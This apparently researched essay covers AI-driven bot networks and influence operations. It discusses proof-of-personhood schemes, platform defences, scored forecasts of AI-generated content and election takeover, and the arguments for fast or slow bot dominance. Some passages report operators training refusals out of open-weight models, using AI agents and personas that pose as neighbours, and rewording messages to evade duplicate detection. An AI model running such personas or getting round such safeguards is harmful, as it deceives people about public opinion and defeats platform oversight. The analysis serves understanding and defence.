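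A new platform can't use account age, because every account is new. Digg, a link-sharing site launched in 2004, reopened to the public on 14 January 2026 and closed on 14 March, according to TechSpot (2026). Its chief executive, Justin Mezzell, blamed "an unprecedented bot problem". Within hours of the reopening, spammers had noticed that Google still gave weight to links from Digg. The company banned tens of thousands of accounts and used both its own tools and outside suppliers' products, but Mezzell said "None of it was enough", as quoted in 9to5Mac's *Digg shuts down two months after highly anticipated return*.

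Bots may not fully explain the closure, since Mezzell also wrote that Digg was never going to win by competing with established sites as a mere alternative. Still, its experienced founders had expected bots and planned for them, yet lost control within weeks. The bots Mezzell described seemed designed to improve search rankings, and they ruined the site without needing to persuade its users of anything.

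### Proving that a user is a person

Proof of personhood is a way to show that an account belongs to a unique human, ideally without revealing who. A CAPTCHA, such as a puzzle where visitors pick out the traffic lights, is meant to check only that a visitor is human, not whether they already have an account, so one person could solve it for 200 accounts.

The best-known proposal for establishing both is *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024), whose many co-authors include DiResta and researchers from OpenAI, Microsoft and Oxford. An issuer, such as a government office, checks each person and gives them no more than one credential. The person's device can then use cryptography to prove to a website that it holds a valid credential without revealing which one. Each website sees a different pseudonym, which stays the same whenever that person returns.

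If the town forum adopted the system, a resident might appear there only as Member 4821. The same credential would always produce the same pseudonym on the forum, so the forum could ban Member 4821 for good, and the firm with 200 personas would need 200 credentials. The forum wouldn't learn the resident's name, the local newspaper couldn't tell that one of its commenters was Member 4821, and the issuer couldn't see which sites the resident used.

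A proof-of-personhood credential doesn't show who writes the posts. Its holder could let an AI agent use the account all day, or paste in text from a campaign's AI, so the credential wouldn't stop the "cyborg propaganda" described at the beginning. It does limit how many fake personas one operator can create, which helps most against synthetic consensus.

The measures platforms had introduced by late 2026 were weaker and patchier. Reddit asks accounts to prove they are human only if they show signs of automation. It began with checks on the user's own device, such as Face ID and passkeys, while it considered other methods, according to Engadget's *Reddit will prompt some accounts to 'verify humanness' in latest bot crackdown*. A passkey is a login key stored on a device and usually unlocked with a fingerprint, face or PIN.

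| Check | What it shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Passkey | Somebody probably performed a physical action | Whether one person controls many accounts |
| Iris scan, as used by World ID | A unique person enrolled | Who controls the account now |
| Government ID | A document exists for a particular person | Who controls the account now, and who else learns the person's identity |

Reddit's first choice is the least intrusive check in the table, but it doesn't show that each account belongs to a different person. Huffman has spoken favorably of services like World ID, which can show this without asking for a name. He called government ID the least secure, least private and least preferred option, and said Reddit would use it only where the law required it, as in the UK and Australia.

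World ID, from a company Altman co-founded, offers three levels of proof: a selfie, an official document, or a visit to an "Orb" that scans the user's irises. Each business chooses which level to require. Axios' *Sam Altman's "proof of human" company pushes into mainstream services* (2026) reported in April that Tinder was extending a trial from Japan to the United States, that Zoom planned to use the system on video calls and that DocuSign was testing it for signatures. By October the company had released its identity app in more than 150 countries, though the highest level still required an Orb, according to EconoTimes' *World Opens Its Identity App for Downloads in More Than 150 Countries* (2026).

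About 17.9 million people had signed up for World ID by April, only about 1.1 million of them in North America. Reddit had 121.4 million daily users at the end of 2025. Even if everyone with a World ID used Reddit every day, they would make up only about 15% of its daily users, so Reddit could not require a World ID without shutting out most of its users.

Wider use of identity verification would cause other problems. Schroeder and colleagues note that millions of people online have no identity documents, that biometric checks put privacy at risk, and that criminals can hijack verified accounts. Rules requiring real names would also endanger dissidents and whistleblowers. The researchers suggest letting verified people post anonymously and rechecking them from time to time in case an account has changed hands.

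Some people will also sell their proof that they are human. World has paid people to enrol, and the company says at least 400,000 residents of São Paulo enrolled between November 2024 and February 2025. The offer was about 600 reais ($105) in cryptocurrency, according to Global Voices' *‘I sold my iris; now what?’* (2025). In 2023, when the project was called Worldcoin, Gizmodo covered reports that people in China were buying iris data from people in Cambodia, Kenya and elsewhere for as little as $30. The company replied that the buyers were getting verified IDs, not the scans themselves, but those IDs could still let one person count as several on a platform that relies on them.

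Even an imperfect identity check could make a bot network much more expensive. At $30 each, 10,000 verified identities would cost $300,000, compared with $1,000 for the same number of phone verification codes for X. A government could afford that, but a crypto spammer who expects to lose accounts every week probably couldn't. The $30 price is old and came from a small market, and it would presumably rise if large platforms began to require the IDs.

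### Fees, invitations and disclosure laws

A small fee is simpler than an iris scan, and Schroeder and colleagues suggest "symbolic subscription fees". At $1 a month, a real user would pay $12 a year, while fees for the network of 10,000 personas in the earlier example would come to $10,000 a month, about three times its bill for AI-written text. Payments also give investigators another trail to follow. But a state could easily afford a fee low enough for most people, since 1,000 accounts, roughly as many as several known networks had, would cost only $1,000 a month. Fees would also shut out people without a bank card, and Philosophy Bear's objection that they make the internet less democratic applies even to those who could pay.

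Invitation-only communities rely on members to vouch for newcomers. If a new account turns out to be a bot, moderators can see who invited it and stop that person from inviting anyone else. A bot can't get past this rule just by writing well, though it might by deceiving a member over a long period. The people who ran a clone of an Iranian activist's account got into conversations with his contacts by exploiting their trust in him.

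People without connections, such as someone who has just moved to town, are at a disadvantage. According to Schroeder and colleagues, private groups can have better norms and be safer than open networks, but their members may meet fewer people who disagree with them. Private owners also decide what everyone may say, enforce their rules unevenly, and face little outside scrutiny.

Some laws aim to make bots identifiable. A 2018 California law forbids using a bot to mislead people in the state about its artificial identity in order to deceive them into a purchase or influence their vote. Operators can comply by clearly disclosing the bot. The law defines a bot as an account whose posts or actions are all, or substantially all, automated, so it wouldn't cover people who post a campaign's AI-written messages themselves. It also doesn't require platforms to find offenders. The European Union's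 AI Act requires companies to design conversational AI systems so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious.

Such laws work best on organisations that can be located and have a reputation to protect, such as a shop that runs a customer service bot. A foreign intelligence agency won't label its accounts that pose as Americans, so someone must detect them before the law can be enforced, and detection is prone to error. Labels still make it easier to separate honest bots from the rest. Reddit has adopted a similar rule that puts an "[App]" label on permitted bots, so an unlabelled account has fewer legitimate reasons to behave like software.

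### Would platforms act if bots became intolerable?

Scott Alexander argued on Astral Codex Ten in 2023 that these defences don't all have to work now. As a well-known blogger, he already dealt with many strangers who tried to befriend him to win his support for something. He mostly ignored them and talked to people he knew, people others vouched for, or people who had said something interesting. He thought the best online communities were like villages, with jargon and standards that an ordinary chatbot would probably fail to imitate.

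If such social filters failed, websites could require users to prove they are human. Google or Facebook might vouch for people whose accounts showed years of normal messages. As a last resort, sites could charge for accounts. A propagandist could pay for one account but not for thousands, and a single account that wrote to thousands of people would attract moderators' attention.

His main argument was that before bots got so bad that sensible people logged off for good, social media companies would have strong reasons to take "draconian anti-bot measures", and users would have strong reasons to put up with them. Since such measures seem possible in principle, he thought they would probably happen. He was more worried that companies and governments would use bots as an excuse to strip people of their privacy.

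Alexander's point about chatbots failing to imitate a community has held up worst, since 2024 models imitated Reddit users well with minimal instructions. His point about incentives has held up better, at least at Reddit. The company sells advertising and licenses its conversations to AI developers, and both kinds of customer want real people. One member of a forum for Reddit investors wrote that the entire value of the company's data lies in human opinions. Reddit's checks on bots remain limited, but Alexander expected harsh measures only when bots threatened to drive users away, and so far they have not driven Reddit's users away.

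Reddit's users have also tolerated unpopular changes. In 2023 the company began charging for access to its data through its API, the interface other companies' software uses. Communities across the site shut down in protest. Reddit kept its prices and reopened the most popular communities by threatening to replace their moderators. In October 2026 Huffman announced in a post that Reddit would become a "primarily logged-in experience", starting with trials outside the United States. By that evening the post had about 200 comments and a score of zero.

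Reddit's requirement that people log in to read supports Alexander less than it appears to. People already needed an account to post, so the requirement does little about bots that post. Huffman said the change was aimed at scrapers, which copy the site's content without permission, and he also cited personalisation and better advertising. According to McKay, logged-in users and app users bring in more than 80% of Reddit's revenue, and visits from search engines had fallen. A company may well adopt strict measures, but it will choose ones that suit its business. Several users said they would leave if Reddit made ID checks compulsory, and losing them would not help the company or its advertisers.

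Other platforms may have less reason to act. Fake accounts raise the activity figures that bring in revenue, and Schroeder and colleagues argue that users can't punish a platform for bots they don't recognise. Advertisers may also struggle to hold platforms responsible. An investment research firm, LevelFields, sued Reddit over automated clicks on its adverts, but a judge dismissed the case in December 2024, ruling that Reddit's contract did not oblige it to exclude fraudulent clicks from the bill. To change platforms' incentives, Schroeder and colleagues propose that they publish audited figures for bot traffic and stop paying for content that bots spread. If platforms refuse, regulators could cut them off from advertising markets or app stores, though the researchers warn that governments might use such powers selectively.

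Digg poses the opposite problem for the argument. Bots became intolerable there almost at once, and the company had a strong incentive to stop them, but it closed before it found anything that worked. If strict measures require a large staff and years of user data, they may work for the biggest platforms but leave fewer alternatives for people who dislike how those platforms apply them.

It is also getting harder for outsiders to check how well platforms catch bots. X and Reddit now charge for data that researchers once got cheaply or free, and Telegram publishes nothing about the accounts it removes. Reddit makes 100,000 removals a day, but without independent access to its data, nobody outside the company can estimate how many bots it misses. Schroeder and colleagues want platforms to give researchers access in ways that protect users' privacy.

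Alexander's mechanism depends on people noticing that something is wrong. It should work reasonably well against spam, which annoys everybody. But the quiet bots in the second town forum sounded like neighbours while they distorted residents' idea of local opinion. No resident would have found this intolerable, so none would have asked the moderator to require a fee or an identity check.

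## What fast timelines have been proposed, and how have they fared?

Forecasts that AI would produce nearly everything online by 2025 or 2026 have missed by a wide margin. The best-known forecasts about elections concern 2028, so they can't be judged yet, and some will be hard to judge even then. Sceptics have so far been right that large amounts of AI content would not by themselves persuade many people, but some of them underestimated how good the models would get.

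### Where "90% by 2026" came from

The best-known figure comes from *Facing reality?* (2022), a report on deepfakes by Europol, the European Union's police agency. It cites experts who think that "as much as 90% of online content may be synthetically generated by 2026". The report's only source for this claim is *Deepfakes*, a 2020 book by the consultant Nina Schick.

Schick was also repeating other people's estimates, and the claim changed from one telling to the next. Her article *We need to talk about data*, probably from 2020, mentioned experts who expected 90% of online video to be synthetic within five to seven years. Counting from 2020, the middle of that range is about 2026, which may explain Europol's date. In April 2021 she told Wiblin and Harris (2021), in *Nina Schick on disinformation and the rise of synthetic media*, that some experts expected up to 90% of online audiovisual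 content to be synthetic by the end of the decade, which she called "a really punchy stat". Riva Media's speaker biography, *Nina Schick author, advisor and speaker, specialising in Generative AI*, also gives 2030 as the date in her book, but applies the figure to all online content.

The predicted date moved closer after ChatGPT came out. In January 2023 Schick said that "we might reach 90 percent of online content generated by AI by 2025", according to PetaPixel's *90% of Online Content Could be Generated by AI by 2025* (2023). At a panel on AI in Hollywood that month, she included content generated "at least in part" by AI, according to RightsTech's *Could 90 Percent of Content Be AI-Driven by 2025?* (2023). This makes the forecast much easier to meet, because a human article with one AI-written paragraph would count.

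It isn't clear who the original experts were. In *The hope and peril of synthetic content* (Schaefer, 2021), Schick said she had spoken to many people at synthetic media start-ups. She has advised one such company, Synthesia, which sells AI video. In *The chaotic future of AI video is coming soon*, its chief executive, Riparbelli (2025), recalled predicting five years earlier that AI would generate 95% of internet content by 2025. Riparbelli could have been one of Schick's experts, though that is a guess. People who sell a technology know it well, but they also have reasons to expect it to spread quickly.

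For text, these forecasts were far too high. About half of new English-language articles in early 2026 were written mainly by AI, and about 24% of all web pages contained AI text in August 2026. If the share of pages with AI text kept rising at its recent rate of 8.1 percentage points a year, it would reach 90% in about 2034.

Video is harder to score because there is no comparable figure. Europol also counts anything "manipulated using artificial intelligence" as synthetic, which could include ordinary phone photos that software has sharpened. All these forecasts concern the output of content, most of which would have nothing to do with bot networks.

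### 99% by 2030

Timothy Shoup of the Copenhagen Institute for Futures Studies gave an even higher figure, which his colleague Hvitved reported in *What if 99% of the metaverse is made by AI?* (2022). Shoup would bet on AI generating 99% to 99.9% of the internet's content by 2025 to 2030, but only if GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, "gets loose". Hvitved warned in the same paragraph that forecasting any particular percentage was "a futile exercise".

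The article doesn't explain what "gets loose" means. If Shoup meant that anyone could run such a model without restrictions, this has already happened, since people can download much better ones. The early end of his range has passed without anything close to 99%, and the late end is four years away.

For pages with AI text to make up 99% of the web, there would have to be more than 300 times as many of them. Of every 100 web pages in August 2026, about 76 had no detectable AI text. If those 76 stayed online and people wrote nothing more, the number of pages with AI text would have to rise from 24 to 7,524. Software could write that many, but someone would have to want them or expect to make money from them, and an archive or search engine would have to collect them before anyone could count them.

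### The last human election

In early 2023, shortly before OpenAI released GPT-4, Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin, co-founders of the Center for Humane Technology, gave a talk about the dangers of AI. Raskin said that "2024 will be the last human election", which implies that people would still decide the 2024 election but lose control of later ones.

Raskin said that candidates would become figureheads and that "whoever has the greater compute power will win". AI would write campaign messages, test them across the whole population and create bots that spent years building relationships with voters. If this happened, the bots would take up a lot of people's attention and probably distort their idea of public opinion.

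The forecast will be difficult to score even after 2028. Campaigns don't publish how much computing power they use, and a rich campaign can buy more of everything, so the side with more computing power might win because of its television adverts. *Clowns to the Left, Jokers to the Right*, a 2023 newsletter from The Connector, called the argument "off the wall" and accused Harris and Raskin of exaggerating the power of tools while neglecting the states and corporations that use them. One reader added that people would still write and manage all the programs, so it was unclear in what sense an election would stop being human.

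Raskin also said that 2023 was the year when "all content-based verification breaks", meaning that a voice or face would no longer prove who someone was. AI did make voices and faces much easier to fake, but some services still accept selfies as weak evidence of identity, so the forecast was wrong if "all" is taken literally. Otherwise it is too vague to score, because Raskin gave no failure rate.

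The historian Yuval Noah Harari made a similar forecast in 2024, calling it "quite likely" that "AIs will already play a bigger role than humans" in the 2028 US presidential election. Boys Who Cried AI, a website that tracks such predictions, credits *The Guardian* with the quotation. The forecast is still open, and it may stay open after the election because "role" is undefined. If AI writes most of the adverts and social media posts, Harari could claim to have been right, but a sceptic could reply that people chose the candidates, paid for the adverts and cast the votes.

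### What happened in the 2024 elections

Many people expected AI to cause trouble in 2024, when 72 countries with 3.7 billion eligible voters held elections. *The Washington Post* warned in an April headline that deepfakes threatened to "upend global elections" and that no one could stop them.

Schneier and Sanders (2024), in *The apocalypse that wasn't*, looked back on 2024 after the US election. They found plenty of AI-made deception but no clear sign that it had changed a result. Voters in New Hampshire received phone calls in a faked Joe Biden voice telling them not to vote in the Democratic primary, but the calls did not seem to make much difference. AI-generated pictures of hurricane damage and false celebrity endorsements also seemed to have little effect.

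Campaigns also used AI openly. In Tokyo, Takahiro Anno, an obscure candidate for governor, had an AI avatar answer 8,600 questions from voters and finished fifth out of 56. Imran Khan, Pakistan's former prime minister, used a clone of his voice to give speeches from prison. Schneier and Sanders also judged OpenAI's ban on political uses of its models ineffective, even though the company had rejected a quarter of a million requests for images of candidates. Lack of access to the technology therefore can't explain the shortage of dramatic effects.

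Jackson and Conroy (2024), in *Apocalypse later?*, reached a similar view three weeks before the US vote. They interviewed nine specialists, surveyed a larger group and brought many of them together in January 2024 to discuss possible attacks. Many participants doubted that a single high-profile deepfake would do much, partly because national media would quickly debunk it. They also pointed out that crude fakes already worked. In 2020 a video that made the US politician Nancy Pelosi seem drunk spread widely, though it was manipulated without generative AI. Microsoft's investigators reported in August 2024 that many hostile groups had tried AI and then gone back to simpler methods.

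These specialists expected AI to make existing threats more common in the short run and to deepen distrust in the long run. Jackson and Conroy compared the risk to cancer rather than a heart attack. The short-run forecast has held up well. It is too early to judge the long-run forecast, and deeper distrust would be hard to attribute to AI because trust in American institutions was already low.

Both reviews are better evidence about deepfakes than about bot networks. Journalists can find a fake recording of a president and ask whether it changed anything, but they would have much more trouble finding fifty personas who spent the year agreeing with one another in local Facebook groups. The absence of a scandal in 2024 rules out the most dramatic predictions, but it is weak evidence about quiet campaigns.

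### Kokotajlo's story about 2026

In August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo published "What 2026 Looks Like", a story describing his best guess for each year. He correctly expected chatbots to become hugely popular, models to reason at length before answering, and AI assistants to arrive in 2026. But he also expected AI propaganda to increase hugely from 2024, along with more AI censorship and partisan AI systems that would trap people in separate versions of the internet, and people in the story call it "a miracle that the US isn't in a civil war".

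His propaganda forecast concerns perceived opinion, and perhaps irreversibility, because people who had moved to separate internets might find it hard to return. He told Collier, "I think I basically missed this" (*Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, 2026). AI propaganda increased less than he had feared, and liberals and conservatives did not move to entirely separate technology. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* also lists the propaganda boom among the story's few misses.

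Kokotajlo's forecast failed even though he did not overestimate AI in general. He predicted that hundreds of millions of people would talk to chatbots in 2026, and by his count the figure is already in the billions. He used to blame the failure on governments, companies and campaigns being slow to use AI for manipulation, but told Collier that he was no longer sure.

He also gave a political explanation. In 2021 many technology companies seemed to favour the left in their moderation decisions, and he had expected them to automate this and drive conservatives to build their own internet. Instead, moderation became less fashionable, some companies moved towards Donald Trump, and Elon Musk bought Twitter. Companies also rarely have data on how people's views change, which they would need to train a model to shift those views.

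Kokotajlo hasn't ruled out that he was right. The people who run bot farms don't publish their results, so he thinks the effect of bots could be negligible or as large as he predicted. He admits he still reads Reddit comments to find out what ordinary people think, although he knows bots could easily exploit the habit.

### When bot traffic passes human traffic

Matthew Prince, the chief executive of Cloudflare, forecast in March 2026 that bots would generate more web traffic than people by 2027. Whether the forecast holds depends on what counts as traffic. By Cloudflare's count, bots had already overtaken people in requests for web pages in 2025, but they made only 35.5% of all requests in the third quarter of 2026. That share had risen by 5.4 percentage points in a year, and at the same pace it would pass half in 2029.

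By Imperva's figures, the change happened in 2024 at the latest. The same milestone can therefore fall in three different years, and we could not use any of them to date a bot takeover of public debate.

The *Science* article on AI swarms is hard to score this way because its claims are conditional. Schroeder and colleagues later forecast that mixtures of people and AI would come before autonomous swarms. The four agent-run campaigns reported in September fit that forecast, because people still chose the targets.

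### The sceptics' forecasts

Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier argued in the *Harvard Misinformation Review* in 2023 that fears about AI misinformation were overblown. In Jackson and Conroy's summary of the argument, more content need not have more impact, because it still has to compete for attention. There was already far more misleading material online than anyone could read.

Most of the evidence since then supports this, from the Burke Institute's tiny following to the few plays AI music gets on Deezer. But the argument has no deadline, so it can never be conclusively confirmed. It is also less convincing about synthetic consensus, because a bot that comments early in a busy thread doesn't need to attract an audience. People are already there to read about the subject.

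Scott Alexander made himself easier to score. After arguing in 2023 that chatbot propaganda would have little effect, he gave probabilities for what would be true in 2030 on Astral Codex Ten:

| Alexander's forecast for 2030 | Probability |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 10% of readers will say they had a good friend for over a month who turned out to be a chatbot, or whom they strongly suspect of being one | 95% |
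| Readers' median estimate of how many people they follow on Twitter are secretly chatbots will be 5% or less | 85% |
| The same estimate will be 1% or less | 60% |
| Humans will write most of the top ten blogs in Substack's politics category | 90% |
| AI won't be able to write blog posts as good as one of his better posts (the 75th percentile) | 45% |

All five are still open. The first three depend on what readers notice, so they could come true even if a bot network were very successful. Suppose that 30% of readers have had a chatbot for a friend without knowing it, and that a quarter of those later find out or become suspicious. Only 7.5% would then answer yes, and Alexander would win his bet even though the world was fairly close to his Very Bad scenario. The answers could also overstate the problem if people began to suspect real friends.

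The last forecast, which implies a 55% chance that AI will write posts as good as his by 2030, is in tension with his argument. He expected to screen out bots partly by talking to people who had said something interesting, and an AI that wrote that well would often pass that test. He acknowledged that very good chatbots might be pleasant company, in which case people would have less reason to keep them out.

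Some of Alexander's informal predictions have been less accurate. He wrote that Alex Berenson argued against COVID vaccines much better than he expected chatbots to "for many years". Three years later, AI models beat champion debaters at changing people's minds in text conversations. Persuading someone in a conversation isn't the same as writing a popular newsletter, but it is hard to believe Alexander expected this result. He also joked that chatbots with establishment views would reach "version 10.0" before anyone released a disinformation bot. By 2026, one person in Bangladesh had automated the production of false news videos.

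### The scores

| Forecast | Made in | Test of a takeover | Score in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Riparbelli: 95% of internet content from AI by 2025 | 2020 | Output | Missed for text; no good figure for video |
| Schick's experts: up to 90% of audiovisual content by 2030 | 2021 | Output | Open |
| Europol: as much as 90% of online content by 2026 | 2022 | Output | Missed for text; no good figure for video |
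| Schick: 90% of online content by 2025 | 2023 | Output | Missed for text; no good figure for video |
| Shoup: 99% or more by 2025–2030 if GPT-3 "gets loose" | 2022 | Output | Missed for 2025, open for 2030 |
| Kokotajlo: a boom in AI propaganda and a divided internet by 2026 | 2021 | Perceived opinion, perhaps irreversibility | Missed, by his own account |
| Raskin: 2024 the last human election | 2023 | Attention and perceived opinion | Open until 2028, and vague |
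| Harari: AI plays a bigger role than humans in the 2028 US election | 2024 | Unclear | Open, and vague |
| Prince: bot traffic passes human traffic by 2027 | 2026 | Output, in the loosest sense | Met for page requests, open for all requests |
| Schroeder and colleagues: mixtures of people and AI before autonomous swarms | 2026 | Perceived opinion | Right so far; no date |
| Simon, Altay and Mercier: more AI content need not mean more impact | 2023 | Attention | Right so far; no date |
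| Alexander: five probabilities | 2023 | Mostly attention and perceived opinion | Open until 2030 |

### Why both sides keep getting it wrong

The most common mistake is to treat the amount of AI content as a measure of its influence. Forecasters who expected AI to generate 90% of content usually went on to describe confused voters and collapsing trust, as if one led directly to the other. The same mistake can also lead to reassuring conclusions. The figure of about 52% for AI-generated content comes from a sample of published articles and doesn't measure how many people read them, but UTS (2026), an Australian university, took it as a possible sign that "we still like to consume information written by human beings".

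Repetition made the 90% figure look better supported than it was. Axios' *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet* (2025) attributed it to Europol without the words "as much as", and UTS later changed it to 92%. Readers who saw it in several respectable places might reasonably have assumed that several groups had calculated it, but all the versions may go back to a few people in the AI industry. Shoup's forecast is also easy to misquote, because "99% by 2030" sounds much more confident without the condition that GPT-3 gets loose.

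Sceptics have tended to judge future bots by the models they had just tried. Alexander doubted in 2023 that any chatbots were much good at producing disinformation. Jackson and Conroy cited a study in which AI-written headlines did slightly worse than human ones, but it tested GPT-3, which was already four years old. They warned that newer models might change the result. The argument that bots will struggle to find readers has lasted better than the argument that they write badly, probably because it depends much less on the model.

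Those who predict disaster often make the mistake of assuming that people will quickly use whatever AI makes possible. Kokotajlo's story shows how wrong this assumption can be even when the technical forecasts are good. Operators whose existing methods work may see little reason to change them.

During elections, both sceptics and alarmed commentators tend to look for a single dramatic event. If a deepfake doesn't swing the result, sceptics call the danger exaggerated, and alarmed commentators move their predicted date to the next election. Neither response deals well with slow change, such as a rise in the number of accounts posing as neighbours on local forums. That could continue for years without any one event that confirms a forecast.

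## How fast could a takeover come from here?

Kokotajlo predicted much of the progress in AI but was wrong about propaganda, so we can't judge from rapid progress alone how soon bots could take over. People who expect a fast takeover have to explain why operators would now start using what the models can do, and those who expect a slow one have to name obstacles that better models won't remove.

### The case for speed

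The argument for a fast takeover needs four premises:

1. AI agents can do the work of an influence operation, or soon will.
2. Models that anyone can run without safeguards are only months behind the best ones.
3. An operator with one capable agent can cheaply run thousands.
4. Plenty of operators have a motive to do so.

The best evidence on what agents can do comes from software. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need to do tasks that the model completes half the time. The figure was about one hour in March 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that it is doubling about every 3.6 months and that public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks. At that rate, 27 hours would become about seven working weeks in a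 year and almost 14 working years in three years.

The three-year figure is unreliable. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results for 228 tasks and 26 models and found that equal proportional increases in task length were not equally hard for models. Models got from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute ones much more easily than from 30-minute tasks to five-hour ones, although both are tenfold increases.

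Agents also do worse on real work than on benchmarks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes how the company's own researchers use coding agents. The agents finished 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help, according to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026). *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) reports that, at an 80% success rate, the benchmark trend implies task lengths 33 times those seen inside OpenAI and 41 times those seen inside Google. Naam's article is a polemic against fast forecasts, but OpenAI's 46% also suggests that benchmarks overstate how well agents do real work.

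The benchmark is a poor guide to influence work because success is harder to check there than in programming. A program either passes its tests or fails them, and developers can train a model on millions of these results. Training is harder when success is vague or slow to confirm, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in *MIT Technology Review*. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff considered none of the designs useful. It is at least as hard to check whether a campaign has changed townspeople's minds about a bypass. The gap between programming and these vaguer tasks may not last, since newer models have moved from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar" on the design task within a year.

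A programmer's code also doesn't try to ban the programmer. Platforms change their defences when they notice an attack, and a persona has to avoid mistakes for months, whereas a coding agent can usually try again. A persona that stays in character on 99% of days has only a 37% chance of getting through 100 days without a slip. (One slip often does no harm, and people make them too.)

On the other hand, much of an influence operation consists of very short tasks. Replying to a neighbour about ambulances takes a person two minutes, and models could do it in 2023. Longer time horizons matter more for planning a campaign and running it without supervision. In the campaigns of September 2026, people still did most of the planning and management. Better AI strengthens this premise, but most of the gain would be in management, since the writing is already good enough.

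### How far behind are open-weight models?

Open-weight models, which anyone can download, lag the best models by about two to seven months, depending on the estimate. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, looked up when a publicly available closed model had first matched each open-weight model's score on a general index. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from China, matched the score that closed models had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

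| Measure | Open-weight lag |
|---|---|
| General index, Kimi K3.1 Pro at release in November 2026 | 64 days |
| General index, Kimi K3.1 Pro on 3 December 2026 | 93 days |
| Length of software tasks | about 4.4 months |
| General index, Amazon Ergo on 3 December 2026 | 177 days |
| Cybersecurity tasks | 6–7 months |

The figure for software tasks comes from Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), which fitted a trend to METR's data. Mozilla campaigns for open models, but its estimate is in the middle of the range. It implies that the best closed model handles tasks about 1.7 times as long as those the best open model can handle. The cybersecurity figure comes from Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, published by the research group Epoch AI. None of these figures measures influence work.

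The lag has not shrunk steadily. Llama 3.1 was 71 days behind when it was released in 2024, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind at its release in 2025, and Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind at its release in 2026. Raschka adds that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, in which case the true lag is longer.

Because of the lag, a leading company's safeguards delay the operator of a bot network by months. If Claude refuses to run a thousand fake voters, a downloadable model of similar ability will probably exist by the following summer, and its users can train the refusals out of it, as the developers behind the September campaigns apparently did. Developers of open models could prevent this by withholding their best models, and they and their governments would have more reason to act as models became more capable. So far, that pressure has not stopped the releases.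 Mozilla reports that the US government debated a ban on open weights in the summer of 2026 and decided against it. A later ban would not remove the copies people already have.

### Cheap copies and willing operators

Copying an agent requires only computing power, not training or recruitment. In the earlier cost example, text for 10,000 personas cost about a cent per persona per day. *Human-Centred Risk Mitigation for AI-Mediated Information Manipulation* adds that a model can write many versions of a message with the same meaning but few words in common, so software that searches for duplicates may not recognize them as copies.

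That price is for agents that read a thread and write a few lines. Agents that reason for hours cost far more. Udinmwen reports that some AI researchers run up bills of $23,000 a day for coding agents, about 200 times the daily text bill for the whole imaginary network. But an operator could put one expensive agent in charge of thousands of cheap ones, much as the manager program in *IO Factory* guides its operators. Even then, cheap political text does not establish what a complete campaign would cost, as Schroeder and colleagues point out about experiments with small models on ordinary computers. Further progress should make copying even cheaper.

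Many groups already have a motive to manipulate online information. Meta has removed covert influence networks that originated in 81 countries and targeted at least 135. Of these networks, 53 came from Russia, 41 from Iran and 14 from China. Iranian state propagandists used Claude to draft the doctrine for their campaigns and, as DiResta notes, to plan the Supreme Leader's funeral. Operators also persist when they achieve little. Doppelganger's adverts disappeared from Meta's platforms in late January 2026 and returned in March with the same tactics, although Meta blocks most of them.

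But wanting to influence people is different from wanting to take over. The Russian operators who targeted Hungary wanted a particular result in one election and didn't need most of Facebook. If bots came to dominate a large platform, it would probably be a by-product of many narrow campaigns and scams. Better AI lets people act on weak motives they already have. A quarry company that wouldn't pay fifty people to pose as locals might pay a few dollars a day for software to do it.

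### The case for delay

Five premises support a slower takeover:

1. Working accounts and real readers are scarce.
2. Organisations adopt new tools slowly.
3. Defenders can use the same models as attackers.
4. Bots compete with one another for attention.
5. Political persuasion pays less than fraud.

Only about a tenth of the 10,000 accounts IntelEye bought worked, which is good evidence that accounts are scarce. Meta also considers platform defences a bottleneck for AI-run operations. But Meta's report describes a network of more than 500,000 accounts and Pages that used AI-generated posts to find targets for gift-card fraud, so accounts are evidently not scarce for everyone. Better agents could make accounts easier to get by registering them, ageing them and answering simple checks, but not where a site requires proof that each account belongs to a different person. People's reading time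 is a harder limit, because AI can take a larger share of it but better models won't add hours to the day.

The evidence on slow adoption is mixed. Meta blames "human, technical, and organizational bottlenecks" for holding back full automation, as in ordinary companies. But operators took up generative AI almost universally in roughly a year. Writing tools spread fast because one employee can start using them alone, while automating a whole campaign requires managers to trust the software with their budget and secrecy. Better AI would weaken this obstacle more than any other on the list. Many operators also hire contractors, so one contractor that automates its work can pass the benefit to all its clients. Slow adoption might delay a takeover by a few years, but a ten-year delay seems unlikely.

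Defenders already use AI. Meta used LLMs to remove a terrorist organisation's accounts as it tried to return. It also filters material from known influence operations out of its training data, which should make LLM grooming by those operations harder. Platforms that pay for the best closed models have them months before open-weight models catch up. But platforms have to avoid deleting real people's accounts, while an attacker can keep operating after losing nine accounts in ten, so progress in AI could favour either side. Meta expects the next phase of the contest to depend more on scale and speed of adaptation than on the quality of content. Better AI also won't give a platform a reason to remove fake accounts if they increase its revenue.

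Bot networks compete with each other for readers' attention. If a forum's members spend 10% of their reading time on bots, one network could have all of it, but ten equal networks would get 1% each. Cheaper AI brings in more rivals, which shrinks each operator's share and makes any single false consensus harder to sustain, since the other networks will be arguing about something else or taking the opposite side. However, the attention test counts all bots together, and members could end up reading almost nothing but bots without any operator getting its message across. Competition is therefore a much better defence against synthetic consensus than against flooding.

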